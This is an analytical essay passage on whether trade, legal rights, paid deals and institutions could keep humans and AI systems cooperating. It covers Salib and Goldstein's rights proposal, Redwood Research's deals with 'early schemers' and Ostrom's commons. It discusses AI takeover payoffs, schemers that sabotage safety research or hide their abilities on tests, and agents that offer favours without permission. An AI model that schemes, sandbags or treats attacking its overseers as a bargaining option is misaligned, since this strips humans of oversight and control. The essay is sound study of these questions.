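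This kind of right also leaves humans worse off, because they lose whatever the AI gains from it. They would therefore be tempted to withdraw it later, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger and wanted to act while they could still win. An AI that expects this will behave as if it had no rights.

### From one conflict to many trades

A contract can leave both sides better off. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 from a trade and 1 without it. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both will cheat unless something stops them. If a court makes the cheat compensate the other party and pay legal costs, each ends up with 2. Each then does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does.

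Humans and AI couldn't use a contract to rule out war, since the winner could abolish the courts. But a court can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, then 1,667 deals give each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would rather keep trading.

For these deals to be worth making, an AI would also need to be able to own property and to sue people who harmed it. Otherwise, people could take its earnings or force it into a deal by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it imprisoned. The merchants' creditors couldn't recover their loans, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones.

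However, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. An AI that could do these things might gain power quickly, and people would find it harder to judge how powerful it was.

The damages a court awards are a designed incentive, but nobody pays either side to stay at peace. If the model is right, designed incentives make the trades possible, and the value of future trades then keeps both sides from going to war.

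### Are the payoffs right?

Salib and Goldstein's figure of 1,667 deals does not account for the chance that trade will end. They suggest that valuing future deals less would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the chance of an ending is very small. If each deal has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, all future trade is worth an average of 300 to each side, while an attack is worth 5,000. Trade is worth more than an attack only if this chance is below 0.06 per cent.

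The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if the attacker lost everything it had earned from trade. An AI that could keep its earnings would compare the attack only with future trade, so a long history of peaceful trade would not by itself make an attack less attractive.

Whether cooperation lasts depends on how much the two sides gain from trade each year compared with what one side could seize by attacking. If an attack would bring in as much as 20 years of trade, the relationship must have at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year for trade to be the better choice. The relationship falls far short of this if a model expects its developer to replace it within a year or two, unless the model cares about what its successors will gain.

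Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to trade too, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, that likelihood must be at least 50 per cent, but if trade is worth 14,000, 10 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights could also help here, by showing AI systems that humans intend to trade.

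They support their argument with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is evidence that people value peace more when they profit from it. It is weaker evidence about a party that can copy itself and may soon be much stronger than its trading partner.

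The model also treats humans as one player and AI as another. In practice, one company could delete an AI system while others were trading with it, and the system might not be able to tell which humans were responsible.

### Would rights make humans lose influence faster?

An AI with money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI's ability to win a war doesn't matter if it gains more from peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent.

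If the AI's wealth raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent, however, it expects 72 per cent from a war and humans expect 8 per cent. Peace still saves 20 per cent, but humans would accept any share above 8 per cent to avoid a war. Rights could therefore prevent violence while humans' share of resources shrank, which is close to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

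Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems should keep their rights only if they don't use their wealth to become more dangerous to people. Owning property would make this condition easier to enforce in one respect, because a court could fine an AI instead of shutting it down. But someone would still have to find out what the AI had bought and be strong enough to take it away.

A court can't bind an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to such a system. They expect AI to reach this point late, partly because of comparative advantage and partly because people losing a war could destroy what the AI wanted. Their proposal is therefore meant for a middle period, of unknown length, when AI is strong enough to threaten people but would still lose something by fighting them.

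### Who bears the loss when AI is wrong?

Codreanu's claim that stable cooperation is impossible without institutions doesn't depend on a future conflict. It concerns people who already rely on AI and bear the loss when it makes a mistake. Codreanu states the condition for reliance to be worthwhile as an inequality:

value of the AI's information − cost of using it − expected loss left with people > 0.

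Codreanu's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which a lawyer relied on false output from a language model. The consequences fell on the lawyer rather than the model.

In an invented example, an AI saves a lawyer $500 of research and takes $100 of time to use. There is a 2 per cent chance that a false citation will cost the lawyer $30,000, an expected loss of $600. The net value is $500 − $100 − $600 = −$200, so the lawyer shouldn't use it.

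If the developer agrees to pay half of any loss, the net value to the lawyer rises to $100. But the developer now expects to lose $300, so together they are still $200 worse off. Sharing the risk creates value only if it changes what someone does. If it led the developer to halve the error rate, together they would gain $100.

Sharing the risk can also make people less careful. If the lawyer bore the whole expected loss of $600, it would be worth spending $150 on checking to remove the risk. But if the developer bore 80 per cent of the loss, the lawyer's share would be only $120, less than the cost of checking.

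The inequality therefore describes when relying on AI is worthwhile, and it doesn't prove that cooperation without institutions is impossible. The net value can be positive without any new institution, as when someone asks for a recipe and a bad result would do little harm. The inequality also leaves out the AI's payoff, so it can't be used to predict whether an AI will keep helping. And the enforcer that McAvoy and colleagues studied could align a self-interested partner without an outside authority over the two of them.

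The stronger claim would be true by definition if "cooperation" required both parties to answer for their failures. Codreanu also makes a weaker claim, that the net value is negative in many high-stakes uses, and acknowledges that the framework needs testing.

Codreanu uses the term *structural defectors* for organisations that deploy AI without keeping proper records or making anyone responsible for errors, and so pass the losses on to users. Because they save money this way, competition is unlikely to stop them. One remedy is to pay for AI according to its performance, as *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends. This needs only ordinary contract law and would leave the supplier with part of the cost of bad work.

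Other proposals would govern the relationship as a whole. Under *incentivized symbiosis*, people and AI agents would have a social contract, kept on a blockchain (a shared digital record), that sets rules and consequences for both. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions keep the relationship reciprocal and ensure that people can reverse what AI does.

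In Chakraborty's simulations, an index of how well humans and AI did together was 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. The equations assume that governance reduces conflict, so part of its benefit is built into the model. Even with governance, the outcome depended heavily on how developed AI was at the start. AI came to dominate in about 40 per cent of the starting points Chakraborty tried.

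### Paying AI systems to cooperate

A developer could make a deal with an AI system before the law gives AI any rights. In 2025, Julian Stastny and two co-authors proposed this in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A *schemer* is an AI that secretly works against its developers. An early schemer has almost no chance of taking control itself, and its developers will soon replace it with a stronger model that probably has different goals. It may therefore do better by helping people than by waiting for an AI takeover that wouldn't benefit it.

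Suppose such an AI values full control at 100 and has a 1 per cent chance of getting it, which is worth 1 on average. People promise it something worth 5, and it thinks they are 40 per cent likely to keep their promise. The promise is worth 2 on average, so the AI should accept. If its chance of taking control were 20 per cent, people would have to promise something worth more than 50. They can therefore promise much less to weaker AI systems.

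In return for payment, the AI might reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. Since the AI can't own money, the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees acted on the AI's behalf. The foundation could hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. An AI that was waiting to be paid would also have a stake in humans staying in control.

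Redwood Research sees credibility as the main obstacle, because an AI can't easily tell a real promise from a fictional one. Negotiating is also risky for the AI. If it admits that it has been scheming, people keep that information even if the talks fail, while the AI by default forgets the talks.

A later post, *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais*, reports that Redwood Research's proposal and *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, a 2025 piece by Lukas Finnveden, both treat making human promises credible as a key bottleneck. The post considers this problem easier to solve than either of them does, and gives more weight to the possibilities that the gains from a deal may be too small and that people may be unable to verify what the AI promises. For example, if AI improves very fast, developers may go quickly from being able to control a model without paying it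 to being unable to offer it enough.

Kindness could also weaken these deals. If an AI's wishes are very easy to satisfy, developers may have a moral duty to satisfy them whether or not it helps. The AI would then get what it wanted anyway and have less reason to accept a deal. The post favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, such as paying a model to show that it had been hiding its abilities on a test.

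It is still unknown whether real models would accept such deals and keep them, and this is hard to test. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on games about AI safety, includes a version in which the other player promises compensation and the model reads that someone has verified the player's reliability. But a model that distrusts promises in its instructions has no more reason to believe the claim of verification.

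It is also unclear whether payment would motivate models. In a test from *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), a model can choose between a task that earns it 1 credit and one that earns another model 100. According to the instructions, each credit is worth about a dollar, and a model whose balance falls below zero will be shut down. If a model still chose to earn credits for the other model, payment would be unlikely to secure its cooperation.

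AI agents already make informal offers to one another. *Trilemma* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents acted for employees who had to settle which of them would take on a piece of work. Of 180 agents, 31 imitated human bargaining by offering a favour, such as reviewing the other employee's work, in return or as a goodwill gesture. Only one offer seems to have affected the outcome. None of the agents had permission from the employee who would have to do the favour, so they could not guarantee that it would be done.

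### Rules without a central designer

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities often settle disputes through informal norms and reputation instead of going to court. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this would work in a large economy of people and AI systems that don't know each other.

The economist Robert Sugden showed how such norms can arise without anyone planning them. One of his examples is a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast, where the first person to reach a stretch of shore after high tide could gather the driftwood into piles and claim each pile by placing two stones on top.

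Suppose two people want a pile of wood worth 4, and a fight over it would leave each with −2 on average. They follow the rule that whoever arrives first keeps the wood. A latecomer who expects the first person to fight does better to walk away with 0, and a first person who expects the latecomer to walk away does better to stay and get 4. Neither person gains by being the only one to break the rule, so it can last without police or a contract. The opposite rule, that the latecomer takes the wood, would be just as stable.

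A *convention* like this is closer than a contract to cooperation without designed incentives, because nobody adds a reward or penalty. People and AI systems could develop conventions too, for example about when an agent should ask before acting. But a latecomer who could take the wood without getting hurt would have no reason to walk away. Like courts, conventions of this kind therefore fail when one party can win a fight with little harm to itself.

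The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for a long time without ruining them. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September, and each boat then moved along one spot every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. They worked out these rules over about ten years of trial and error. A fisher who found another boat in his spot would know at once that its owner had broken the rules.

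Codreanu draws on Ostrom and Sugden to argue that cooperation with AI needs institutions. Neither Ostrom nor Sugden thought that a central authority had to supply them, but Ostrom's cases don't show that people can cooperate without designed incentives. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed farmers to send only as many cows to the shared pasture as they could feed over the winter. The farmers themselves designed the penalty, a fine that an official imposed on anyone who sent more.

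In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that most of the lasting arrangements met. People and AI systems meet them only in part:

| Ostrom's condition | People and AI systems today |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may take part | Partly: companies control access to their own models, but not to copies of published ones |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Partly: many organisations set their own rules, but users often bear the loss from errors |
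| A say for those who live under the rules | Little: developers make most of the rules, and users who dislike them can mainly just leave |
| Monitors who answer to the participants | Partly: developers and outside evaluators test models, but few of them answer to users |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Partly: developers can restrict, retrain or retire a model, but people who break a promise to one usually face no penalty |
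| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Only between people or companies, and often not cheap |
| Freedom to make their own rules | Only for people and companies |
| Several layers of rules in large systems | Partly: companies, professional bodies and governments all have rules on AI |

People come closer to meeting these conditions with each other than with AI systems. A law firm and a model's developer can agree on rules, check whether the other follows them and go to court if it doesn't. The model can't do any of this on its own behalf. Such institutions can hold companies accountable for what their AI systems do, but they can give the systems a reason to cooperate only through how companies train and select them.
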